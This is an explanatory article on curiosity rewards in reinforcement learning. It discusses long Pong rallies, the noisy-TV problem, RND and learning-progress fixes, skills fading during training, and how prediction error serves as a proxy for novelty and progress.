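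*Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by another group, reports the same fault with a different curiosity reward. It uses a forward model that can represent several possible outcomes of one action. Its two-player Pong episodes reached a length of 10,000 before the colors changed and the policy crashed. If that figure counts the agent's decisions, each lasting four frames, a game took about 11 minutes at 60 frames per second. The 2018 method with random features got similar results after twice as much training, so the long games don't depend on one group's code or one version of the reward.

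### Cooperation or contest

The 2020 paper describes its two players as trying to beat each other until they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The evidence for an equilibrium was the length of the episodes. Two evenly matched competitors can have long rallies, but the researchers did not report whether either player could have gained by playing differently.

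In the experiment by Burda and colleagues, one network moves both paddles and receives one reward, the prediction error on a screen that both sides share, so competition between the paddles makes little sense. If the left paddle sends the ball past the right one, the network loses the rest of the rally and gets no separate reward for the left side to make up for it. Its best strategy is for each paddle to hit balls that the other can return. "Cooperation" describes the play well, although only one learner is coordinating the two paddles.

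An earlier experiment shows how much rallies change when two players benefit equally from keeping the ball in play. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two separate networks to play each other, with rewards based on points, not curiosity. The player who missed always got −1. The researchers varied the scorer's reward from the usual +1 down to −1, where a miss was equally bad for both players. After training, they averaged the results over ten games.

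| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before a serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

The fully cooperative players hit the ball about 90 times as often per point as the competitive ones. The cooperative average is rough, with a standard deviation of 543 hits, because the players only sometimes managed to keep the ball going almost indefinitely. They did this by moving to the upper edge of the field and hitting the ball straight across. The two players had separate networks, so a shared interest in avoiding misses is enough for players to cooperate without sharing a network.

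But rallies can also be short because players who have a reason to cooperate haven't learned to do it well. With a reward of −0.5 for scoring, both players lost out whenever a point ended, yet they hit the ball slightly less often than the competitive pair.

The cooperative players also put off serving. The player who had just scored had to press a button to put the ball back in play, and since further play could only bring penalties, the players learned not to press it. They then served mainly through the random actions the researchers had built into their play. Some versions of Pong discourage this delay. In the one the Farama Foundation documents, a player who waits more than two seconds to serve loses a point's worth of reward, and the clock restarts.

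In the curiosity experiments, an episode gets longer whether the players are hitting the ball or waiting to serve. The code for two-player Pong includes the serve button and doesn't penalize waiting. A curious agent should have little reason to wait, since a screen where nothing happens soon becomes predictable. But episode length alone can't show that the extra time went into rallies. For evidence of that, Burda and colleagues also had videos of the agents playing.

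### How to test the explanation

The curves show that the games got longer. One explanation is that the agent avoids ending the rally because the next serve is familiar, but Burda and colleagues did not test this separately. A test could start every point differently, with the ball at an unfamiliar place and speed and a new pattern in the background. If the agent keeps the ball in play because serves are familiar, its rallies should get shorter, and it might even learn to miss on purpose. If hitting the ball is rewarding enough in itself, the rallies should stay about as long.

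It would also help to count paddle hits, wall bounces and waiting time separately, as Tampuu and colleagues did. Their cooperative players settled on flat shots that almost never touched a wall, which made the ball easy to return. A forward model would soon learn to predict these shots, so a curious agent should keep varying its angles and speeds, even though this makes misses more likely. If its rallies were just as flat, prediction error would be a poor explanation for why they last.

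For the one-player game, researchers could continue training the agent with the score as its reward. If it began winning almost at once, it probably could already place its shots and had lacked only an incentive to do so. If it needed about as much training as a new agent, it had probably been losing because it lacked skill.

### Juggling without an opponent

The Roboschool juggling task has one paddle, two balls and no opponent. The paddle moves in two dimensions, and Burda and colleagues divided each into five levels, which gave the agent 25 actions. This paddle is harder to control than one in an Atari game, but the agent still learned to hit the balls. The researchers counted bounces to measure how much it interacted with the balls.

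Juggling has no second player, so the agent can't have learned to hit the balls by competing, or from an opponent that kept returning them. The result supports the first step of the explanation for Pong, that hitting a ball produces prediction errors that reward the agent. With two balls, the forward model has more to predict, since each hit changes one ball's path while the other is still moving. The bounce count is better evidence that the agent hits the balls than that it controls them, because a paddle that moves around a lot will hit some by accident. Juggling also has no points to win or lose, so it can't show whether the Pong agent prolongs rallies because the serve after each point is familiar.

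## Attraction to flashing scoreboards, danger and random noise

The juggling agent was rewarded for hitting the balls because their paths were hard to predict. Static on a television screen is also hard to predict, and an agent rewarded for prediction error gets the reward whether or not it can learn from the error. Some curious agents therefore keep repeating an action even though they learn nothing from its results.

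### Four sources of prediction error

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues listed four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- **Too little data.** The model has seen few similar examples, as when an agent enters a room for the first time. More visits reduce the error.
- **Randomness.** The outcome varies even when the situation and the action are the same, as with a coin toss.
- **A model that cannot fit.** The model lacks information it needs or is too simple for what it has to predict. A door on a hidden timer looks random to an agent that sees only the last four images.
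- **Learning dynamics.** The model could represent the right answer, but training fails to find it.

Prediction error measures novelty only when it comes from too little data. Error from other sources can stay high in a situation the agent has met thousands of times. A single prediction error usually combines error from several sources, and the agent receives only the total.

The noisy-TV problem is that an agent rewarded for its prediction errors is attracted to randomness it can never learn to predict. The name comes from a thought experiment in which an agent stays in front of a television showing static. In the August 2018 study, Burda and colleagues pointed out that the same problem can arise without true randomness if the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too simple or information is missing.

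### Why a coin toss keeps its reward

Suppose an agent can toss a fair coin, with heads coded as +1 and tails as −1, and its forward model predicts the number p. The average squared error is

½(1 − p)² + ½(−1 − p)² = 1 + p²

This is smallest when p is 0, so the best prediction is a value that never occurs, and the error is exactly 1 on every toss. More practice cannot reduce it. The table compares the coin with a learnable transition. The transition's error also starts at 1, but each repetition halves the gap between the predicted and actual values.

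| Repetition | Reward from the learnable transition | Reward from the coin |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1 |
| Third | 0.06 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 1 |
| Return from repeating it forever, with γ at 0.99 | 1.3 | 100 |

The two look equally rewarding at first. To earn more reward than the coin gives, an agent has to keep finding new things whose prediction error averages above 1 per step, which gets harder as it learns the rest of its world.

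The remaining error is the variance of the outcome, so it depends on how different the possible outcomes are as well as how uncertain they are. If heads were +10 and tails −10, the agent would receive a reward of 100 per toss, although the result would be no harder to guess. Randomness that changes the whole screen can therefore attract the agent much more than randomness in one corner.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, proved a related result for surprisal. If a model updates its beliefs perfectly, then on average

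surprisal = information gain + entropy of the noise

If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the first toss has a surprisal of one bit. All of it is information gain, because the toss reveals which kind of coin it is, and later tosses have no surprisal. When the agent knows that a coin is fair, every toss has a surprisal of one bit, and all of it is noise. An agent rewarded for surprisal gets the same reward for the first toss of either coin, so it can't tell from that reward whether it has learned anything.

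### Four attractions from 2018

The best-known examples of these attractions come from OpenAI and its collaborators. Only the Bowling agent had curiosity as its sole reward.

| Behavior | Rewards during training | Likely source of the prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling strikes | Curiosity alone | A flashing scoreboard |
| Changing television channels in a maze | Curiosity and a reward for reaching the goal | Random channels |
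| Going back and forth between two rooms | Forward-model curiosity and the game's score | Sticky actions |
| "Dancing with skulls" | RND and the game's score | Dangerous situations the agent has rarely seen |

OpenAI reported that its curious agent played Bowling better than agents trained directly on the score. The researchers thought the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict. If they are right, the high score was a by-product of making the scoreboard flash. They did not report testing this by covering the scoreboard.

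The Bowling comparison also favors curiosity somewhat, because the other agents learned from a clipped version of the score. Clipping usually limits each reward to between −1 and 1, so a large gain in points counts no more than a small one. Those agents may have had little reason to aim for strikes.

In their August 2018 study, Burda and colleagues did not see agents get stuck on noise in the games, possibly because Atari games are deterministic unless researchers add something like sticky actions. To demonstrate the problem, they put a television in the Unity maze and gave agents an action that changed the channel at random. Agents in this maze also received a reward for reaching the goal.

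The television slowed learning drastically, whether the forward model predicted random features or inverse-dynamics features, but some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. The goal reward gave them a reason to leave the television, so the experiment doesn't show how long an agent with only curiosity as its reward would have stayed there.

Inverse-dynamics features were supposed to filter out irrelevant randomness, but they probably failed here because the agent controlled the television. A new channel is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so a network trained to infer the agent's actions benefits from encoding the picture on the screen.

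When the researchers replaced the RND reward with forward-model error and kept the rest of the method the same, including the score, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. With sticky actions, an agent near the boundary can't know whether its next step will take it into the other room.

A short calculation suggests why the boundary was more attractive than other places where actions can stick. If the agent crosses with probability q, and the features of the two possible screens are a distance D apart, the smallest possible average error is

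q(1 − q)D²

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for prediction error kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game used sticky actions, which means it sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. In the middle of a room, a repeated action shifts the character by a few pixels, so the possible next frames are nearly identical. At the boundary between rooms, it decides which room fills the screen, so the possible frames are very different and the prediction error stays high. The agent earned a final average of 400 points, compared with 8,152 for an agent using random network distillation (RND). Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior in Private Eye and Pitfall.

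Once the RND agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept playing with dangerous objects, which the researchers called "dancing with skulls". In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges.

The researchers suggested that dangerous situations are hard to get into and therefore rare in the agents' past experience. If so, the error came from too little data, and the agents were attracted to novelty, not noise. But dancing supplies more data, which should gradually make it less rewarding. It may have lasted because the skull and the player can be in many combinations of positions, though the researchers did not test this. The score also affected when the dancing began, since the agents started after they had run out of easy points.

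### Sticky actions without the score

The two-room agent also received the score, so its result doesn't show what sticky actions do to an agent with only curiosity. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) tested this with BYOL-Explore, which had explored more than 20 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge without the score. With sticky actions added, the curiosity-only agent stopped making progress almost immediately. The paper's corrected version, BYOL-Hindsight, found most of the rooms under the same conditions. Without sticky actions, the two methods found about the same number of rooms, so the correction did not make the agent less curious about things it could learn.

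The correction rewards an agent for outcomes that it still can't explain in hindsight. Jarrett and colleagues give the example of betting that a hidden die will land on six. You can't predict that you will lose, but if you know the rules, you can explain a loss afterwards by inferring that the die landed on one to five. In their method, one network takes the situation, the action and the outcome and produces a list of numbers that should describe only the luck involved. Another network reconstructs the outcome from that list, the situation and the action. The agent's reward is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows when the list contains information about the situation or the action. Without this penalty, the list could be a copy of the outcome, and every reconstruction would be perfect, even in places the agent had never seen. For a fair coin, the list only has to record which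 side came up, so the reconstruction is exact and the reward is zero.

In theory, the reward falls to zero once the networks have learned everything they can. In the experiments, the reconstruction error became very small but didn't quite reach zero. Sticky actions also made the game harder to play, which the correction can't change. With sticky actions, BYOL-Hindsight found about a quarter fewer rooms and earned about three quarters fewer points than without them.

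Jarrett and colleagues also tested different kinds of noise in a small maze, again with curiosity as the only reward. The agent could see only the 5 by 5 grid of squares around it, and it had to get past four blocks to explore the whole maze. They ran each setting three times.

| Noise in the maze | BYOL-Explore | RND | BYOL-Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passed all four blocks | Passed all four, then lost interest | Passed all four blocks |
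| The blocks move at random | Got little further than the second block | Explored the whole maze | Explored the whole maze |
| Random pixels cover a quarter of the images | Did worse than with moving blocks | Did worse than with moving blocks | Did as well, after a slightly slower start |
| Random pixels appear whenever the agent does nothing | Chose to do nothing endlessly | Explored much less | Did as well as without noise |

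The Atari game Bank Heist, in which the player robs banks and escapes from the police, has similar traps without any added noise. Banks reappear in random places, and the player's dynamite explodes at unpredictable times. BYOL-Explore made little progress in the game, while BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher.

The curiosity-only version of BYOL-Hindsight finished with more points than the version that also received the score. Jarrett and colleagues suggested that curiosity leads the agent on to new cities, while the score encourages it to stay and rob more banks, which increases its risk of being caught. They expected the agent with both rewards to overtake the other eventually. The result suggests that seeking novelty can also lead to progress in a game where noise makes ordinary prediction error useless. It doesn't mean that curiosity is generally the better reward for this game, because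 the order was different with sticky actions.

The researchers then tested both methods on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, with sticky actions and no score. BYOL-Hindsight improved on BYOL-Explore in a large majority of them. The researchers ran each game only once, so the individual results are less reliable than those for Montezuma's Revenge.

### Whether RND is immune to noise

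OpenAI wrote that its design choices make RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem". RND predicts a fixed network's output for the image the agent is currently looking at. That output is always the same for the same image, so randomness in what happens next doesn't affect what RND has to predict. The predictor can also have the same architecture as the fixed network, so it can represent the correct output.

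This argument works well for a television with ten channels. A forward model can never predict which channel comes next, but RND has only ten pictures to learn, so its error on all of them falls. The argument also applies to the boundary between two rooms, since both rooms soon become familiar. It is consistent with the evidence from Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent trained on the RND reward alone found up to 21 rooms despite sticky actions.

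The argument is weaker for static. Images of random pixels almost never repeat, so the predictor has too little data to predict them accurately, even though the fixed network's output for each image never changes. Jarrett and colleagues noted that if the noise is varied enough, the predictor may never learn the fixed network's output well. The agent that could summon random pixels by doing nothing is an example.

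*Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a similar test in which the agent carries a television and can watch it at any time. Each viewing shows a new image of white noise, and the RND reward was highest for these images. The agent watched less often when it was given a memory that measures how new each surprise is, but the television still gave the highest reward.

Hou and colleagues measured the effect in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car moves in a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. Adding this action cut RND's coverage from 45.5% to 28.0%. It reduced the coverage of a method based on inverse-dynamics features more sharply, from 90.9% to 12.8%.

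The MountainCar agents also had three small task rewards at random locations, so curiosity was not their only reward. Some of the loss may come from reduced exploration time rather than attraction to the noise, because the car stops whenever the agent chooses the noisy action, even by accident.

RND's error can also be too low in new places if the predictor learns to copy the fixed network even on images it has never seen. In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested for this by training a predictor on many handwritten zeros and varying numbers of examples of another digit. The error on new images of the other digit was high when the predictor had seen few examples and fell as it saw more, so they concluded that ordinary training doesn't cause this problem.

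*Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) shows mathematically that the error can collapse on unfamiliar inputs when the fixed network's output lacks the kinds of variation that the predictor would get wrong. An agent using the original reward could therefore ignore something new even in a world without noise. The proposed remedy is a fixed network whose output varies at a scale the researchers choose. In experiments, this made the reward better at telling new inputs from familiar ones.

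### Rewarding what the agent learns

Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding improvement instead of error in 1991, and several recent methods return to that idea. Hou and colleagues' version, Learning Progress Monitoring, trains an extra network to estimate how large the forward model's error was before its latest update. The reward is

r = expected log error before the update − log error after it

For the coin, the error is 1 before and after, so the reward is log 1 − log 1 = 0. For the learnable transition, the reward on the second repetition is log 1 − log 0.25, or about 1.4.

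The first test of the reward used pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same picture of a 0, while a 1 was followed by a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. An earlier method, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps. Until then it gave the two transitions different rewards, so an agent using it might have preferred the random one.

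They also ran each version of their curiosity-only 3-D maze ten times. One version had a wall of flickering random pixels, and another showed the agent a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. The new agent reached 1,434 of the 2,176 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method both times. In the maze without either distraction, a method that compares each image with the agent's memory of the episode was slightly ahead, reaching 1,276 places.

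Based on the averages, the new agent reached about 1,269 places in the clean maze, around 165 fewer than with the noisy wall. Noise is unlikely to have helped it explore, so part of this difference may be chance. The difference is also larger than the agent's average lead of 95 places over the next-best method, so although the results are good evidence that the agent resists noise, they are weaker evidence that it explores better in general.

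Elmoznino and colleagues compared surprisal with two rewards for learning progress. One measures how much learning from an observation improves the prediction of that observation, and the other measures how much it improves predictions of later ones. The agents had no task reward, and the researchers tested what a model could predict from the data each agent collected.

In one experiment, agents chose where to measure an unknown function. The measurements were noisy on some squares of a checkerboard and precise on others. Agents trained on surprisal went to the noisy squares, and their data were less useful than data from measurements taken at random. As training continued, their reward rose while the quality of their data fell.

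Another experiment used Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a secret code of colored pegs and learns how close each guess was. Without noise, the surprisal agent did about as well as an agent trained to find the code. The researchers then added noise by changing every peg of one color to a random color before the agent received feedback. The surprisal agent did worse than random guessing, while both learning-progress agents still did well. An experiment on the effects of potions on stones had a similar result.

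These tasks are simpler than video games because the result of each trial doesn't depend on what the agent did before. The prediction model had also finished training before the agents started. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that in general environments, no reward based on a limited number of such a model's predictions can always match information gain. Success in Mastermind therefore doesn't guarantee success in a game like Montezuma's Revenge.

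Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) proved in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rewards based on information gain fall to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how its environment works. Prediction error lacks this property. Information gain can rarely be calculated exactly, so they used approximations, such as the disagreement among several models. Their agent, which also planned ahead, did substantially better than the methods they compared it with, including on tasks that involved only exploration.

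Noise can also attract agents whose rewards don't depend on prediction error. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that might ring one day. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. Play keeps the display on, and its digits and colors respond to the buttons according to a random rule the agent already knows.

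Inspection is the better way to explore, because an agent that knows the display's rule can generate equivalent digits and colors for itself. But the best policy for a surprisal reward is always to play, whatever the discount factor. Play is also the best policy for a reward for rarely seen observations, once the agent has at least 64 steps, and for a reward for influence over what happens next. These are proofs about the best policy for each reward, so an agent still in training might behave differently.

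Viteri and colleagues found that some rewards for changes in belief can also fail, because several small updates may earn more than one large update that reveals everything. Total undiscounted information gain avoids this problem and always ranks better exploration higher, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent considers all of them possible.

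## Behaviors that appear, fade and are lost during training

When an agent driven only by curiosity masters a skill, the results become predictable and the skill stops earning reward. The agent may then lose the ability to do things it once did well, and it may never settle on one way of behaving unless it finds a source of noise. A television showing static, for example, can keep it watching indefinitely because the static stays unpredictable.

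### When a skill stops earning reward

The curiosity-only agents in Montezuma's Revenge scored highest when they interacted with some of the game's objects. Burda and colleagues attributed the agents' uneven scores to the reward fading as these interactions became repetitive, which left the agents with no incentive to continue.

A behavior can disappear well before its reward reaches zero, because it takes up time the agent could spend elsewhere. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an unexplored passage ahead is worth 10. Collecting a gem first takes ten extra steps, with the gem's reward arriving after five. The delay costs

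10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.96

If the gem's reward falls from 5 to 1.25 to 0.31 on successive visits, its discounted value is about 4.75, 1.19 and 0.30, so the detour is worthwhile the first two times but not the third.

Now suppose the object is a key that opens the passage. Even if picking it up earns nothing, the agent has a reason to fetch it, because it can't reach the new area without it. The key loses its value only when that area becomes familiar too. Behaviors that lead nowhere new therefore disappear sooner as their reward fades.

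An agent that stops doing something may have lost only the incentive, in which case it could start again as soon as someone rewarded it. Or it may have lost the ability, because the same network produces all its behavior and learning something new changes the weights that produced the old behavior. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

A curiosity reward that fades is useful when the agent also has a task. Caron and colleagues argue that the reward should disappear once the agent understands its surroundings, because a permanent one can keep the agent from learning the best way to do the task. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), for example, a simulated robot received both a curiosity reward and a reward for obeying commands such as "push red cube". After 60,000 rounds of training, it carried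 out 85% of commands it had not trained on, compared with 41% without curiosity. Unlike a curiosity-only agent, the robot continues to be rewarded for using what it has learned, because the reward for obeying a command doesn't shrink with practice.

### A robot arm and a humanoid over 100,000 episodes

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) followed these changes in two simulated robots. One was an arm with a three-fingered gripper, working with two cubes in a bin with sloping walls. The other was a 20-joint humanoid on a flat surface. Each trained for 100,000 episodes with curiosity as its only reward. Episodes lasted up to 20 seconds for the arm and 10 for the humanoid.

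The forward model predicted measurements such as joint angles and cube positions instead of images. The reward was

r = tanh(η · error²)

with η set to 10. The tanh function keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A squared error of 0.01 gives a reward of about 0.10, an error of 0.1 gives 0.76, and anything above 0.3 gives almost 1. Beyond that point, a more violent surprise earns practically nothing extra.

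The agents learned from stored experience as well as from their latest attempts. The program calculated the reward for each experience once, when it used that experience to train the forward model. With 50,000 stored sequences and 64 new ones added at a time, the policy learned from a mixture of roughly 780 recent versions of the reward. Keeping the older rewards may have helped behaviors last for a while after they became predictable.

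The episode counts below are approximate.

| Episodes | Robot arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Early training | Pushes both cubes around, then up the sloping walls, which makes them easier to pick up | Learns to stay upright in the first 2,000 episodes, then stumbles back and forth with low steps |
| 15,000 | Starts to prefer the red cube and lifts it for sustained periods | |
| 25,000 | Picks up a cube reliably without using the walls | |
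| 30,000 | | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| 40,000 | Takes cubes out of the work area and carries them long distances, closer to the ground | Balances on one foot, catches itself when falling backwards and learns to sit down |
| 55,000 | | Goes back to walking, now with quick turns and backward leaps |
| 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Goes back to balancing, with knee bends and stretches |
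| 80,000 | Starts moving both cubes at once | |

Groth and colleagues suggested that lifting the red cube made it more rewarding because the forward model could then mispredict its height too. Learning a skill can therefore create new prediction errors as well as remove old ones. Similarly, swinging its arms led the humanoid to balance in new ways.

The humanoid also returned to earlier behaviors, such as balancing, in new variations. The novelty of these variations could explain why balancing became rewarding again. The forward model may also have become worse at predicting movements the humanoid had not made for a long time. Groth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

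Each timeline comes from a single training run, and the researchers identified most of the behaviors by watching the agents. They reported that varied, recognizable behaviors appeared consistently, but another run might not produce the same ones in the same order.

The humanoid's balance has a simpler explanation than curiosity. The simulator ended an episode early if the robot's hip tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. The reward was never negative, and Groth and colleagues acknowledged that staying upright gave the robot more chances to earn it. This explanation doesn't apply to the 2018 agents that trained without an end-of-episode signal. It also doesn't explain why the humanoid later leaped or sat, since standing still would have kept the episode going just as well.

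### Why the time of observation matters

The arm lifted cubes after 25,000 episodes and balanced them on their corners after 70,000. Testing it at only one of these points would give an accurate but incomplete description of how a curiosity-only agent behaves.

Scores also depend on when the agent is tested. The 2017 Mario agent got much further on the third level when it first arrived there than after more curiosity training on that level.

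Groth and colleagues partly addressed this problem by saving a snapshot of the policy every 100 episodes. They tested each snapshot 20 times, on reaching and lifting for the arm and on walking for the humanoid. The arm lifted best between about 20,000 and 35,000 episodes, which a test only at the end of training could have missed. But the researchers had no score for behaviors they hadn't thought to measure, such as sitting down or balancing a cube on its corner, and noticed these only by watching.

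### Using snapshots to learn a new task

Groth and colleagues then tested whether behaviors from different stages could help a new agent learn to lift the red cube. The new agent's own policy started from random weights, but it could also call on five snapshots from the curiosity run. The snapshots stayed fixed, so further training could not overwrite them. The researchers compared three groups:

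- early snapshots, from the first 10,000 episodes
- middle snapshots, from 10,000 to 20,000 episodes
- late snapshots, from 20,000 to 30,000 episodes.

For comparison, another agent learned the same task with extra hand-designed rewards for reaching and moving the red cube. Over five runs of each version, the middle and late snapshots helped about as much as these rewards. The early snapshots helped less, as one would expect, since the arm was mostly pushing cubes around at that stage.

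It is impressive that policies learned from curiosity could replace rewards designed for lifting, because the curiosity reward had no term for lifting. But the experiment covered only one task, and its "late" snapshots came from less than a third of the way through training, so it doesn't show whether policies from the last 70,000 episodes would have helped more or less. Someone also has to choose which snapshots to keep. Groth and colleagues picked theirs at random within each period and described choosing useful skills as an open problem.

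### What carries over between Mario levels

A snapshot preserves an agent's skill because the saved copy is not trained further. In the Mario transfer tests described earlier, Burda and colleagues instead kept training the agent on curiosity alone and moved it to a different level.

Earlier training helped agents with either kind of feature on level 1-2, which had different enemies and a different layout from level 1-1 but the same daytime colors. On level 1-3, which had night colors, it helped only the agents with inverse-dynamics features.

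The result on level 1-2 fits the example of the key. Jumping over an enemy on level 1-1 eventually becomes predictable and earns little reward, but on a new level the same jump leads to unfamiliar ground, so the agent has a reason to keep the skill.

The night level shows that this also depends on what the agent recognizes. With random features, a change of color may make everything on the screen new to the forward model, so the reward does less to direct the agent towards the rest of the level. Inverse-dynamics features focus on what the agent controls, so the colors may matter less. Burda and colleagues did not test this explanation. They measured progress only on the new levels, so the results don't show whether an agent could still play level 1-1 afterwards.

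### Forgetting the way back

Losing a skill can also cut an agent off from places it has not finished exploring, a problem called detachment. *Go-Explore* (2019) gives the example of an agent with one maze to the west and another to the east. The agent explores part of the west maze, then happens to switch to the east maze and explores all of it. By then it has no memory of the unexplored part of the west maze. The path there is already familiar, so little or no curiosity reward remains to lead it back.

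One possible solution is to let the reward recover over time. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes a 1990 agent, Dyna-Q+, whose bonus for a place increased with the time since the agent last visited it. *tinyDSM* (2026) uses a similar rule to help very small robots choose which skill to practice. A skill's novelty falls by a fixed percentage each time the robot uses it, then rises back towards a maximum while it goes unused. For example, if each use halves the novelty and each idle step restores a tenth of the gap to the maximum, a skill whose novelty falls from 1 to 0.5 is back at 0.76 after seven steps and 0.95 after 22. The robot combines novelty with measures of progress and difficulty, then picks the skill with the highest result.

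Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, objected that regrowing rewards may only repeat the problem, because the agent could keep relearning the path, using up the reward and forgetting the path again. Their method keeps an archive of the situations the agent has reached and how it got there. The agent picks one of these situations and returns to it before exploring. In Montezuma's Revenge, policies trained on the stored routes averaged 43,791 points, against 11,618 for the best earlier method. Because that training also used the game's score, the result shows the value of remembering routes but not what curiosity achieves alone.

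Ecoffet and colleagues also found that an agent can fail to keep a behavior that still earns a high reward. They rewarded a simulated robot arm for reaching rarely visited situations and for placing an object on a shelf, though it never earned the second reward. In all 20 runs, the agent discovered how to close the gripper around the object. In 18 of them, it grasped the object less than a tenth as often as it touched it, although grasping was among the most rewarding things it had found. The researchers attributed this to the random actions the agent took to explore, which kept interrupting a movement that has to be precise.

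### Keeping what exploration finds

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a curiosity reward designed never to run out. It rewards an agent for reaching situations unlike those it has already met in the current episode. The record of those situations is cleared before each new episode, so familiar places become rewarding again. The reward is then multiplied by 1 to 5, depending on RND error, which favors places that are entirely new to the agent. Because the multiplier never falls below 1, the agent always has some reason to revisit everything it can reach.

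A curiosity reward that renews itself can still lead an agent to settle into a routine. The Game Boy agents described earlier, whose record also reset, often repeated a single route. A permanent curiosity reward also distracts an agent from any task it has, so Badia and colleagues trained one network to follow several policies, including one that ignored curiosity and pursued only the game's score.

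One network can also hold many behaviors learned without any task reward. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) describes methods that give the policy an extra input that selects a skill. The reward is higher when the robot's movements reveal which skill was selected. A skill therefore doesn't lose its reward by becoming predictable, as long as it remains distinguishable from the others.

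Other recent methods store the agent's discoveries separately from the policy's current reward. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) rewards an agent for using a computer program in ways that run new parts of the program's code. Each part counts as new only once, so rewards become rarer as exploration continues. The researchers keep the sequences of actions that led to a reward and use them to train the policy and its memory, so a discovery can keep shaping the agent's behavior after it stops bringing rewards. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), robots save skills as written instructions and reusable code, which later network training can't overwrite, although these robots work on set tasks.

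An agent's latest policy is often no better than an earlier one as a starting point for learning a task. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots on eight intrinsic rewards, only three of which were forms of curiosity, for up to 2 million steps. They then gave the robots 100,000 steps to learn a task. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer training before the task either didn't help the robots learn it or made them learn it worse. The longer training may have overwritten useful skills, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

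Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 intrinsic rewards using agents with a world model, a forward model with a memory that can simulate long sequences of events. In Craftax-Classic, the agents explored for 5 million steps without a task. The researchers then discarded the policy, kept the world model and the stored experience, and trained a new policy on the game's reward for 500,000 steps.

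The best agent had explored using the reward from *Never Give Up*. It scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch and had the same 500,000 steps. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well. What an agent learns from curiosity can therefore remain useful even if the policy that collected the experience is lost. But the exploration took 5 million steps, so it would save time overall only if the same world model were used for several tasks, or if steps without a task were much easier to collect.

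Keller and colleagues also varied how long they trained the new policy inside the world model's simulation before letting it practice in the real environment. More simulated training always helped in a simple walking task, but in Craftax-Classic it made the policy worse at learning from the real game afterwards. They suggested that the world model was accurate about familiar situations but poor at representing the steps needed for further progress, so the policy became committed to what the model already covered.

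## Curiosity as a proxy for what the designers wanted

The same kind of reward leads one agent through Mario's levels, keeps another hitting a ball in Pong, and keeps a third watching a television. Prediction error serves as a proxy for novelty, and novelty serves as a proxy for progress through the game. A proxy is a quantity that a program optimizes in place of the outcome someone wants. Either of these proxies can fail even when the other works.

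### Which link breaks

| Behavior | Does prediction error track novelty? | Does novelty track progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through Mario's levels | Yes | Yes |
| Hitting bricks in Breakout | Yes | Yes |
| Prolonging rallies in Pong | Probably | Only until the agent can return the ball |
| Meeting new arrangements of sharks and divers in Seaquest | Yes | No |
| Changing television channels | No | Doesn't matter, since the reward isn't for novelty |
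| Going back and forth between two rooms | No | Doesn't matter, for the same reason |

Randomness makes prediction error an unreliable measure of novelty, because a random channel stays unpredictable long after it has become familiar. RND, BYOL-Hindsight and rewards for learning progress are all designed to fix this problem.

Even a perfect measure of novelty would not teach a curious agent to win at Pong, because it would reward long rallies more than quick points. The ball speeds up during a long rally, and a fast ball is an unusual sight. To make the agent win, someone would have to add the score to its reward or change the game so that winning a point leads to something new.

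Pong may involve both problems. If the forward model is too limited to learn how the ball leaves the paddle, hitting the ball will keep producing errors even after it becomes familiar to the agent. Researchers could check this by tracking the error for one kind of shot during training. The error should shrink towards zero if it comes from novelty, and level off at a higher value if it comes from the model's limits.

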